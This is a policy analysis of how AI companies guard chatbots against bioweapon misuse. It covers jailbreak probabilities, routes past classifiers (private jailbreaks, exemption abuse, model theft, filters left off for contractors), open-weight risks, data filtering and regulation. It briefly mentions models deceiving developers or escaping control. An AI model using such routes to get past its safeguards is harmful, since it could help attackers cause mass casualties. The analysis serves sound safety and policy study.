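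Anthropic replies that someone with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from ongoing advice than from a single conversation. That is probably true of most attackers, but it does not show that a single conversation is harmless. Anthropic adds that its filters are meant to block brief requests too, though it is less confident in them if brief help is enough for an attacker.

In August 2026, Anthropic also argued that the models' poor strategic judgement made it unlikely that anyone could get much out of one conversation. Mowshowitz objects that an attacker's problem may be tactical or just a missing piece of knowledge, and a model does not need good strategic judgement to supply a fact.

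### If one open day is enough

Anthropic quantified one of its premises in 2025, when it expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At one day in ten, such a jailbreak would be available on about 9 days of a 90-day project. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one day with a jailbreak is 1 − 0.9^90, which is above 99.9%.

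The result is very different for an attacker who needs help on many separate days:

| Open days the attacker needs | Chance of getting them in a 90-day project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.05% |

So under the same forecast, the safeguards give very strong protection against someone who needs twenty days of help but almost none against someone who needs only one. Anthropic's conclusion depends much more on attackers needing sustained help than on jailbreaks being rare.

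An attacker could also ask dozens of questions on one open day and save the answers. Those answers would not help with an experiment that fails a month later for a reason the attacker didn't foresee. So the number of open days an attacker needs depends partly on how many problems they can predict.

In practice, a jailbreak usually stays open until somebody repairs it, so the days are not independent. If jailbreaks stay open for nine days at a time, the project has ten nine-day periods, each with a 10% chance of being open, and the chance of at least one opening falls to about 65%. With 30-day openings it falls to about 27%, but an attacker who finds one has a month of uninterrupted help. Slow repairs are therefore a particular problem for Anthropic's argument, because they allow the sustained help it is most concerned about, and its repairs took longer than it had hoped.

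Anthropic's record up to February 2026 was better than its forecast. But even if a public universal jailbreak were available on only one day in 100, the chance that one would be available at some point during the project would be about 60%, again assuming independent days. At one day in 1,000, it would be about 9%. The actual danger is somewhat lower, because an attacker also has to notice the jailbreak, use it before it is fixed and get an accurate answer. For eleven months, however, the contractors whose conversations Anthropic left unfiltered could have avoided the filters on any day without a jailbreak.

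### Whether jailbreaks will stay rare

Anthropic's main evidence that jailbreaks are rare comes from red-teaming, but in 2025 it also argued that few people had a reason to look for them, because the filters covered a small area and legitimate users could apply for an exemption. That argument weakened in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked nearly all biology. Students and scientists who wanted the better model's answers then had a harmless reason to look for a way around the filter, and an attacker could have copied any method they published. The revised filter in August removed much of that incentive for the general public, but not for professional biologists.

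Anthropic also expected the system to become more robust with each repair, because training the classifier against one kind of jailbreak can help it block kinds it was not trained on. The company acknowledged that some future attacks would get past these defences entirely, and that stopping them would require new defences.

It is also uncertain how good a jailbroken answer has to be before it is dangerous. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, and Anthropic admits that it is often unclear whether they are bad enough that the jailbreak no longer counts as highly effective. The danger also depends on the reader, since a trained biologist may be able to correct a flawed answer that would mislead a novice.

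### The other routes

Anthropic considers several ways of getting sustained help without a public jailbreak, and thinks all of them less likely.

| Route | Why Anthropic considers it less likely | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a private jailbreak | Extensive testing finds few, and most make answers worse | Automated searches may make them easier to find |
| Buying a private jailbreak | The seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it, and the buyer would risk detection | Anthropic cannot watch every private market |
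| Abusing an exemption | Anthropic vets exempt users and looks for leaked access keys | Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions |
| Stealing the model | Security controls would stop most attackers | They may not stop states or sophisticated insiders |
| Using a stolen copy that someone else shares | The thief would have to share it widely without Anthropic noticing and acting | Anthropic may be unable to remove every copy |
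| Asking harmless-looking questions | Anthropic designed the classifiers to limit this | The poxvirus grant application got through |

Anthropic's second account is more cautious about some of these routes than its first. In May 2025 it thought an attacker was unlikely to find a private jailbreak in time to use it, but in February 2026 it called this plausible. It first called abuse of an exemption "overall unlikely", and later called it unlikely, "though not implausible". The February list has one more route, which Anthropic removed from the public version. The removal may be necessary for safety, but it prevents the public from judging whether the route is unlikely.

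Several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. If each of the six routes in the table independently had a 3% chance of working for a determined attacker (an invented figure), there would be about a 17% chance that at least one worked. Anthropic gives no probabilities for the routes, so readers cannot repeat this calculation with its figures.

The list also has to be complete, and it omitted the unfiltered contractor platforms. Mowshowitz is sceptical of such lists when Anthropic uses them to rule out dangerous behaviour by AI systems. He is more open to them for weapons, because production may involve a fixed set of pathways and bottlenecks that specialists can check. But even a complete list of the ways to make a weapon would not cover all the ways a company can leave a filter switched off.

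### The estimate for novel weapons

This argument was about known weapons. For novel ones, Anthropic relied in February on the limits of its models' capabilities. In August it published rough probabilities, which Mowshowitz summarises.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor tries to make such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| The actor uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
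| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Anthropic's overall range, per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Multiplying the three steps gives the fourth row. Anthropic's overall range is ten times as high at both ends, as one would expect with about ten such actors. The number ten is an inference from the arithmetic, and Mowshowitz asks how many actors Anthropic has in mind.

The high end of the range is 400 times the low end. Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion and caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. A 1 in 50 chance per decade of a disaster on that scale means an average loss of about $28 billion and 14,000 to 26,000 lives a year. At 1 in 20,000, the average is about $69 million and 35 to 65 lives. The two probabilities would justify very different amounts of spending on prevention.

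Mowshowitz thinks even the high estimates are too low. He would expect more attempts if the actors include large states, particularly if those states believed they could succeed. He also calls the estimated chances of use "crazy low", especially for accidents. If each of ten actors had a 50% chance of making an attempt and the other figures stayed at the high end, the risk would be about 10% per decade.

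The chance of success also depends on how much AI helps, so a company cannot treat that chance as fixed when deciding whether to release a better model. An estimate of the total risk from novel weapons does not show how much of that risk comes from Claude. The difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it would be more useful for that decision.

### Marginal and absolute risk

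That difference is the marginal risk, which Anthropic defines as the risk its systems pose beyond the risk from other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In February, Anthropic rated both risks "very low" for known weapons, which it later corrected to "low", and "low" for novel weapons.

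The marginal risk from one company's model can be tiny even when the industry as a whole is dangerous. Suppose ten companies sell models that are equally useful to an attacker, and together the models raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If one company withdrew its model, attackers could use the other nine, so each company could correctly say that its own model added almost nothing to the risk.

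Anthropic's measure of absolute risk avoids this problem because no company can use its competitors as an excuse. But Anthropic estimates this risk as if its competitors protected their models as well as it does. Some have weaker safeguards, and some publish open-weight models, so the actual danger to the public could be greater than Anthropic's estimate.

Anthropic's former pledge to pause was a promise to keep absolute risk acceptable. Anthropic now treats this as a goal for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Even with these conditions,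 one release without comparable safeguards could lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

### Safety cases and OpenAI's reasoning

In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's argument has this general form but rests mostly on qualitative judgements. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more quantitative approach for a hypothetical developer. The developer first uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. It then puts that estimate into a model of how many would-be attackers the effort would discourage and how much harm the others could do.

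In a simplified version, 1,000 people a year try to use a chatbot to make a weapon, and 1% of them would succeed with an unprotected model and 0.2% with only the internet (these figures are invented too). The unprotected model would add eight successes a year. If the filters stop 95% of the people from getting help, the model adds 0.4 a year. If someone then publishes a jailbreak and the filters stop only 50%, the model adds successes at a rate of four a year until the developer repairs the filters.

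With a risk model like this, a developer can update its estimate whenever testers find a new jailbreak, and can decide in advance what level of risk would make it restrict access. Critics can also see which number they disagree with. But nobody knows how many people would try or how many would succeed, so the result may look far more precise than it is. In 2025, Anthropic gave this kind of uncertainty as its reason for avoiding numbers. Its August estimate for novel weapons shows it is now willing to publish rough numbers, and it could do the same for known weapons.

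OpenAI's public case for releasing ChatGPT agent relied more on stopping the attacker, partly by banning accounts. Bans may work against someone who needs months of help, but they do little against someone who gets the one answer they need before being banned, so OpenAI's argument has the same weak point as Anthropic's.

### Who can check the argument

Anthropic recommends that every leading developer should have to make "a strong argument" on known weapons, showing that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its models. In February, Anthropic judged its own argument strong enough. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

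For novel weapons, Anthropic's recommendation to the industry goes further than its own plans. It recommends protections that even a well-funded, well-staffed attacker would be unlikely to defeat reliably, including by stealing the model. For its own models, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. In June, Anthropic thought a determined state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's abilities without the safeguards. An outside reviewer could therefore find that Anthropic had followed its plan but fallen short of its recommendation.

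Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint members of the company's board, has some power to arrange such a review. According to the policy's version history, Anthropic authorized the trust in April 2026 to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers. Constantin reports that the trust had not requested a review as of August. Mowshowitz thinks it should request one for the next report at the latest.

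Anthropic had an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and produced several criticisms of the section on misaligned AI. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. This kind of review may catch mistakes quickly, but it is not independent, because Anthropic trained the model and chose what it could see.

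A review of another part of the February report shows what independent reviewers can add. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is about the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Reviewers with biological expertise could similarly examine the premise of sustained help by accepting Anthropic's evidence and asking whether the conclusion follows. They would need to see the parts of the threat model that Anthropic keeps private.

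Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that have tested its models. The two government institutes have done the most useful outside work on the filters. Their published work mainly covers how hard the filters are to defeat, and it does not settle how much help an attacker needs. The institutes depend on the companies for access and cannot block a release.

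### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how to comply. Signatories must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They must also generally use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, have a model restricted or withdrawn.

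California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It covers catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model's expert-level help with a biological weapon contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. For each new model they release, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't set a minimum strength for biological filters or require an outside audit, so a company could comply fully with a weak plan as long as it described the plan honestly.

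Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. How much the audits help with biological risk will depend on what the auditors have to judge. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan might have found the gap in Anthropic's filters, but would have no reason to question whether attackers need months of help.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed legislation with stronger rules than California's. It wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and that large developers should have to engage a qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the full risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish any disagreement about the level of risk. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic also suggested ways for the agency to block new models, directly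 or through the courts, if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

One limit it suggests for that power is that the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. The agency would then depend on what the developer or the evaluator had found, so the quality of the evaluator and how much the developer disclosed would matter a great deal.

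The proposed rules on reporting incidents would also miss some serious failures. Anthropic's proposal would require a report within 15 days if someone steals or maliciously modifies a model, a catastrophic risk results in harm, a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, or a model deceives its developer in certain dangerous ways. California's law has a similar list. A company that left its biological filters off for eleven months would have to report it under either list only if the failure led to one of these events.

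## The dispute over releasing or withholding

Nobody has shown that the protections are sufficient, but withholding a model has drawbacks too. Supporters of release think filters keep the risk low enough to give the public most of the benefits now. Supporters of withholding or delay think the possible harm is too great to rely on the companies' assurances. Some scientists and commentators think both sides exaggerate the danger.

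### The case for releasing with protections

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with biology blocked mainly so that users outside biology would not have to wait for a better filter. Anthropic also believes that AI could improve the world most in biology and medicine.

These two benefits support different policies. The public version of Fable 5 could not do professional drug research, so medical progress was mainly a reason to give vetted scientists the less restricted version, which Anthropic could have done without a public release. The case for the public release therefore depends on what people gain outside biology and, since the August revision of the filter, on help with everyday health questions and clinical work.

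Supporters of release also argue that protections improve with use. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filter after the launch, and it learned about the five research projects only because people were using its models. However, much of the improvement does not depend on a public release, because bounty hunters, government testers and automated attackers can test an unreleased system. A release mainly adds knowledge of what real users do, and some of that knowledge comes from misuse that has already happened. Learning from past misuse is acceptable when the harm is as minor as spam, but it is a bad approach when the misuse could cause a pandemic.

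Protections can also get worse after a release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 models responded to 542 questions written by 15 specialists. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, and it answered harmless ones as readily as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

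The companies have won some praise for acting before they had proof. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant at NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, commended OpenAI for treating the agent as High without definitive evidence. Teran also praised the detailed system card, the use of outside testers, the continuous monitoring and OpenAI's biodefence summit with government researchers and non-governmental organisations, and urged other developers to make this level of care standard.

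Teran praised the design shortly after the launch but left open how well it would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers and how quickly it would catch an attacker. Later evidence is mixed. UK AISI eventually needed sophisticated techniques to get past OpenAI's protections, but the Wall Street Journal reported that some people who asked ChatGPT for dangerous instructions received them.

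AI Lab Watch, a blog that examines companies' safety claims, was also fairly positive in *ChatGPT Agent*. It rated OpenAI's work on the agent about as highly as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and above all other AI companies'. But it noted that OpenAI was now relying on safeguards to make a model safe, rather than on the model's lack of dangerous ability as before. It added that the precaution might have come too late, since OpenAI had never explained why the earlier o3's high score on virology questions did not amount to meaningful uplift.

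### The case for withholding or delay

Unlike an epidemic, a delay is reversible, because the company can release the model at any time. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that scientists had not yet agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology, but that they and policymakers were unprepared for it. In The Irish Times's version of the article, he warned that a single failure would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine, and that this trust would take years to recover. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the Financial Times that his organisation anticipated a leap in AI's biological ability like the one Claude Mythos made in hacking. He thought a bioweapon incident affecting a whole society was possible within a year.

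A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of disaster to be justified. Suppose that holding a model back for two months costs its users $2 billion in lost benefits (an invented figure), and that a disaster would cost $13.8 trillion, the estimate Anthropic cites for output lost to COVID-19. On money alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than about 1 in 6,900. If deaths are also counted, an even smaller reduction would be enough. But nobody knows how much a two-month delay would lower the risk, and the delay might not lower it at all unless the company used the time to build better protections.

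Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, gives a reason to think the reduction might be small. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she describes information from a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would still have to get materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. An argument from irreversibility alone would also count against publishing textbooks and releasing every earlier chatbot. Irreversibility is a reason to demand better evidence before a release, but it does not determine how much evidence is enough.

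Many critics object that the companies judge their own work. When Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its AI development outweigh the drawbacks, Mowshowitz replied that "obviously they cannot be objective about this". CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, points out that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that the company voluntarily blocked the users in its five cases, and that no legal guardrails protect the public against such use. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough, so he wants clear triggers for action before a crisis.

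The companies can point to their record. Mowshowitz himself thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good decisions about what to release and when, and he finds Anthropic's rating of biological risk as low but not negligible reasonable for now. The US government has also begun to look at models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a review framework, and CAISI's agreements with the major laboratories cover biosecurity. But the framework is voluntary, and the classified tests the order requires are for hacking. A good record under voluntary rules is also weak evidence of how a company will act when it has more to lose by being cautious.

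Security is another weak point. Mowshowitz considers it unacceptable that Anthropic still protects a model as strong as Model 2 with ASL-3 security, which does not aim to stop state attackers. AI Lab Watch found only one uninformative paragraph on security in the agent's system card. It could not tell whether OpenAI claimed to meet its own security standard, and thought outsiders could not disprove such a claim.

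However, a thief can steal a model that the company has never released, such as Model 2. Releasing a model may increase the risk of theft somewhat, because the company has to run it on more servers, but most of the risk comes from having built it. Poor security is therefore a strong reason to improve security or delay training, and a weaker reason to withhold the model from the public.

The complaint about changing thresholds bears more directly on release. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026, a month before it launched Fable 5, and had already dropped its pledge to pause. Mowshowitz says he now takes such policies seriously but not literally. He expects a company to move a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when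 they think a case should not count, because people in a hurry to launch a product tend to find reasons why it is safe.

Anthropic says in its defence that it wrote the early thresholds before it knew how hard they would be to apply. Mowshowitz accepts part of this, because a company that could never loosen a rule would have to write only weak ones. He objects mostly to the timing and to how easily the companies loosen their rules, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. A company could answer much of this objection by setting the definitions before it tests a model and not changing them until after the release.

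### The case that the danger is overstated

In December 2026, the blogger Noah Smith described in *AI biosecurity* a debate with the futurist Ramez Naam, who thinks a virus able to destroy civilisation is too difficult for anyone to make, even with AI. Smith, who fears such a virus more than any other threat, says a number of biologists also dispute the warnings. They argue mainly that biology needs experiments. A model can check a mathematical proof on a computer, but somebody has to test a virus in a laboratory, and models trained on little biological data soon stop improving. Drew Endy holds a milder version of this view, that chatbots have a limited net effect on present risk. If these sceptics are right, filters protect the public from very little and make legitimate research harder.

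Smith replies that specialists in other fields have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and that AI companies are buying biological data and robotic laboratories to produce more of it. He also thinks the existing literature may contain more than any human has extracted from it. He quotes Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who says that a language model has already combined published knowledge from separate specialties to describe a form of bioweapon that Esvelt had not known was possible.

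Outsiders cannot check Esvelt's example because the details would be dangerous to share, and an idea for a weapon may not work. Esvelt agrees that most ideas in biology fail and that AI cannot yet design such weapons reliably, but he worries about the number of attempts. If each design had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a team that built 1,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If each had a 1 in a million chance, the team's chance would be about 0.1%. Better models might improve the odds for each design, but somebody would still have to build and test them, which the sceptics think is the hard part.

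Naam's argument is about a virus that could destroy civilisation, while the companies' policies also cover less destructive weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, but considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. Someone can think AI will not end civilisation and still want filters against such a weapon. According to Smith, Naam took the risk more seriously once they began discussing defences.

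AI Lab Watch is less worried because it expects more danger from stolen models and from AI systems with harmful goals of their own than from people who misuse a company's service. It thinks such misuse is relatively easy to prevent, and that everyone will notice the problem before it threatens human survival. That may be true, but an attack could kill millions of people without threatening human survival.

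How much the filters hinder harmless use also matters if the danger is small. In SecureBio's test, almost every model answered almost all of the 144 harmless questions, and the model that refused most often still answered 75%. The wrongly refused questions were mostly close to dangerous subjects. A narrow filter therefore seems to hinder ordinary users little, so it could be worth having even against a small danger. The sceptics have a better case against a filter as broad as Fable 5's at launch, and against any filter that keeps virologists from their work.

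### Whether one company's restraint changes anything

Supporters of release argue that if one company holds back a model, attackers will use another company's. The best way to test this argument is to look at what open-weight models can do, since nobody can withdraw them after release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, and SecureBio gives the same figure.

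Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading closed ones. Removing the safeguards was cheap and easy enough for many capable attackers to do. Many of these models also have weak safeguards to begin with. The most cautious model in SecureBio's test refused nearly all questions about dangerous or dual-use biology, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

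There is less public evidence on how well open-weight models do biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports results from August 2025 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. These results are old, and a test score does not show how much the models would help in a laboratory.

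Few developers of open-weight models have filled the gap. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all of the paper's proposed testing standards, and most met none. Governments have not filled the gap either. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot AI was about to publish with open weights, but it deals with hacking, not biology. The four-month estimate is for general ability, so the figure for biology could be higher or lower.

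#### OpenAI's open-weight release

OpenAI published unusually detailed tests when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Because other people could retrain the model, OpenAI's researchers tried to build the most dangerous version themselves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training one version, with web access, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats. This is a better test than asking the ordinary model dangerous questions, because it estimates what an attacker could turn the model into.

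According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, even this version did worse than o3, which the company rated below High. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it.

But it was uncertain whether a model at o3's level was safe. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which SecureBio's testers thought performed at about o3's level, and it had described its earlier models as "on the cusp" of High. OpenAI protected the agent with filters, monitoring and bans, then permanently published gpt-oss, which might have been only slightly less capable. The uncertainty that justified precautions for the agent also applied to gpt-oss, and a mistake about gpt-oss would be harder to correct.

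Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that when developers compare a new model with existing ones, the baseline changes with each release. If each new model increases the available help by 5% and every developer considers that negligible, ten releases will increase it by 63%. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests.

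#### What a four-month lead means

The lead that closed models have over open-weight ones limits what both withholding and filters can achieve. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on some test of biological ability (the score is invented), and the best open-weight model is always four months behind the best closed one.

| Time | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | What restricting the closed model prevents |
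|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 62 | 54 | All dangerous help from AI models |
| In four months | 70 | 62 | Only the extra help that a score of 70 provides over 62 |

Withholding the company's model now delays the first dangerous help from any AI model by four months. A filter that works gives the same delay and still lets most users have the model. The argument that other models will soon catch up therefore favours filters over withholding, but it also means that neither protects for long. SecureBio concludes that even the strongest filters on closed models provide little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's reliance on guardrails.

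Restricting the leading model achieves more than the table suggests. After four months its developer will have a stronger one, so the best restricted model can usually do something that no open-weight model can. That matters most for novel weapons, where the newest abilities are the main concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many people lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, although highly motivated attackers are a concern. A filter on the most popular chatbots could still stop an impulsive beginner.

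The lead also depends partly on what the leading companies do. Other developers can collect a closed model's answers in bulk without permission and train their own models on them. Anthropic warns that these copies may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's releases show competitors what is possible and attract investment. Withholding a model would prevent outsiders from copying it this way and might slow rival developers. A filter that blocked biology would give some of the same protection, because copiers would get few dangerous answers. Nobody has measured how much withholding would lengthen the lead, but the argument that someone else will release such a model anyway is weaker if the first release helps others catch up.

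### Removing dangerous material from training data

The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on filters that run on its own servers. It can instead remove dangerous material from the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous biological topics for this purpose in 2025, and developers used the lists in designing several leading models.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives the best evidence that filtering training data can work for language models. The researchers removed dual-use biology from the data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier built-in safeguards, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

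But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example by a search tool. This is a serious limitation now that many models can browse the web. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the science that remained in its training data.

The results are less encouraging for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models and that people can recover it with common techniques. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that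 nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering. The filtering may have made misuse considerably harder, even though it did not prevent it.

Researchers have also tried to lock a trained genomic model against retraining. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that this made ordinary retraining less effective, but attackers who understood the lock recovered some of the restricted abilities. The review recommends such locks only alongside other protections.

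Removing data before training keeps the model from learning things that a vaccine laboratory may need, whereas a developer can switch off a filter for such a user. One newer technique may solve this by concentrating the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. An attacker who got past the public version's filters would get less dangerous knowledge from it, but the developer would still have to protect the complete version from theft.

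### Courses between full release and none

#### Vetted users first

A company can give a new model to vetted users first and to the public later, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models because of their hacking ability. In biology, this would let medical research benefit early while the company looked for faults with fewer people using the model. RAND favours managed access over blanket prohibitions, and Guerra points to human genome data, which scientists can already use under controls that protect privacy and security.

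SecureBio's test shows how a company might sort biology questions by who should get an answer. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse 249 of the 542 questions for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers and answer 144 for anybody. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, suggests a similar division by skill. It would restrict everyone's access to help with evading the checks on DNA orders, and offer some other dual-use skills in tiers. Few companies divide access this finely. *BioTIER* (2026) found little guidance on access for verified researchers, and most policies distinguish only between public and private access.

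Staged release has two main drawbacks. Vetted biologists are among the people a model could help most with a weapon, so a small first stage is not necessarily safe. Cooperative users' experience with the model also does not show how well a filter will withstand use by the public. Waiting a few months and then releasing the model only postpones the problem. The stage is useful if the company says beforehand what it must learn or fix before moving on, much as Panjabi's call for clear triggers would require.

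#### Release with biology blocked

A model released with biology blocked is almost as useful to a programmer as a full release, and gives an attacker who cannot get past the filter almost nothing more than withholding the model would. The extra danger compared with withholding comes from people who get past the filter, or who reach the model somewhere the company forgot to switch the filter on. Withholding a model from everyone on biological grounds alone is therefore hard to justify, unless the filter is unreliable or a few answers from the model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

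The objection from medicine is stronger, because for a virologist such a release is almost the same as withholding. The loss is small if trusted access follows within weeks, but many specialists waited about three months or longer for the Mythos models' biological abilities. Closed models' lead over open ones is not much longer than that, so a scientist who waited that long could have been using an open-weight model that was about as capable.

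#### Measures outside AI

Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. This screening can stop an attacker who used any AI model, so it does not depend on closed models' lead over open-weight models. Ordered DNA is also harder to replace than a chatbot's advice, since most people cannot make long pieces of DNA themselves.

Esvelt calls the present checks on DNA orders "woefully inadequate", and Gounder also sees weaknesses in them. The US government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in the autumn of 2026, and *Science* reported that biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Screening is also less useful against a state with its own equipment. Smith would therefore control the machines that make DNA as well as the orders, and would have AI systems monitor every biology laboratory in the world.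 This would require far more surveillance than chatbot filters do. He also wants the United States to do it without China's cooperation, which would be very hard.

RAND's approach combines screening with restrictions on information, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and identify the attacker. Guerra thinks a model's safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow down a sophisticated state programme, though the prospect of discovery might deter one. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

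These measures affect how useful a delay would be, but they do not settle whether to release a particular model. Four extra months would do little good if nobody used them, and building a reliable screening system would probably take longer than that. A government that had already begun the work could use the time to finish part of it.

### Where the disagreement lies

Some of the dispute is about facts that researchers could establish. A laboratory trial with current models would show whether better advice helps more novices complete the lab work. Testing open-weight and closed models on the same biological tasks would show how long closed models stay ahead, and therefore how much any restriction helps. It is harder to find out how many people would attempt an attack, or how a well-funded team would use a model, because such people hide what they do.

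Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Suppose releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic and gives tens of millions of people a better tool for their work. Some people would accept that tradeoff, as societies accept risks from other technologies. Others would say a company has no right to impose even a small chance of mass death on people who never agreed to it and may never use the product.

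People also disagree about responsibility. A company may feel that releasing its model does no harm if an attacker could get the same help from an open-weight model. People who believe each developer must answer for the help it gives will reject this excuse, particularly when every developer can use it. Relman, Panjabi and Gounder differ on releasing models, but each points to a failure of public preparation or public rules. For now, the company that wants to sell a model also decides how much risk other people should bear.
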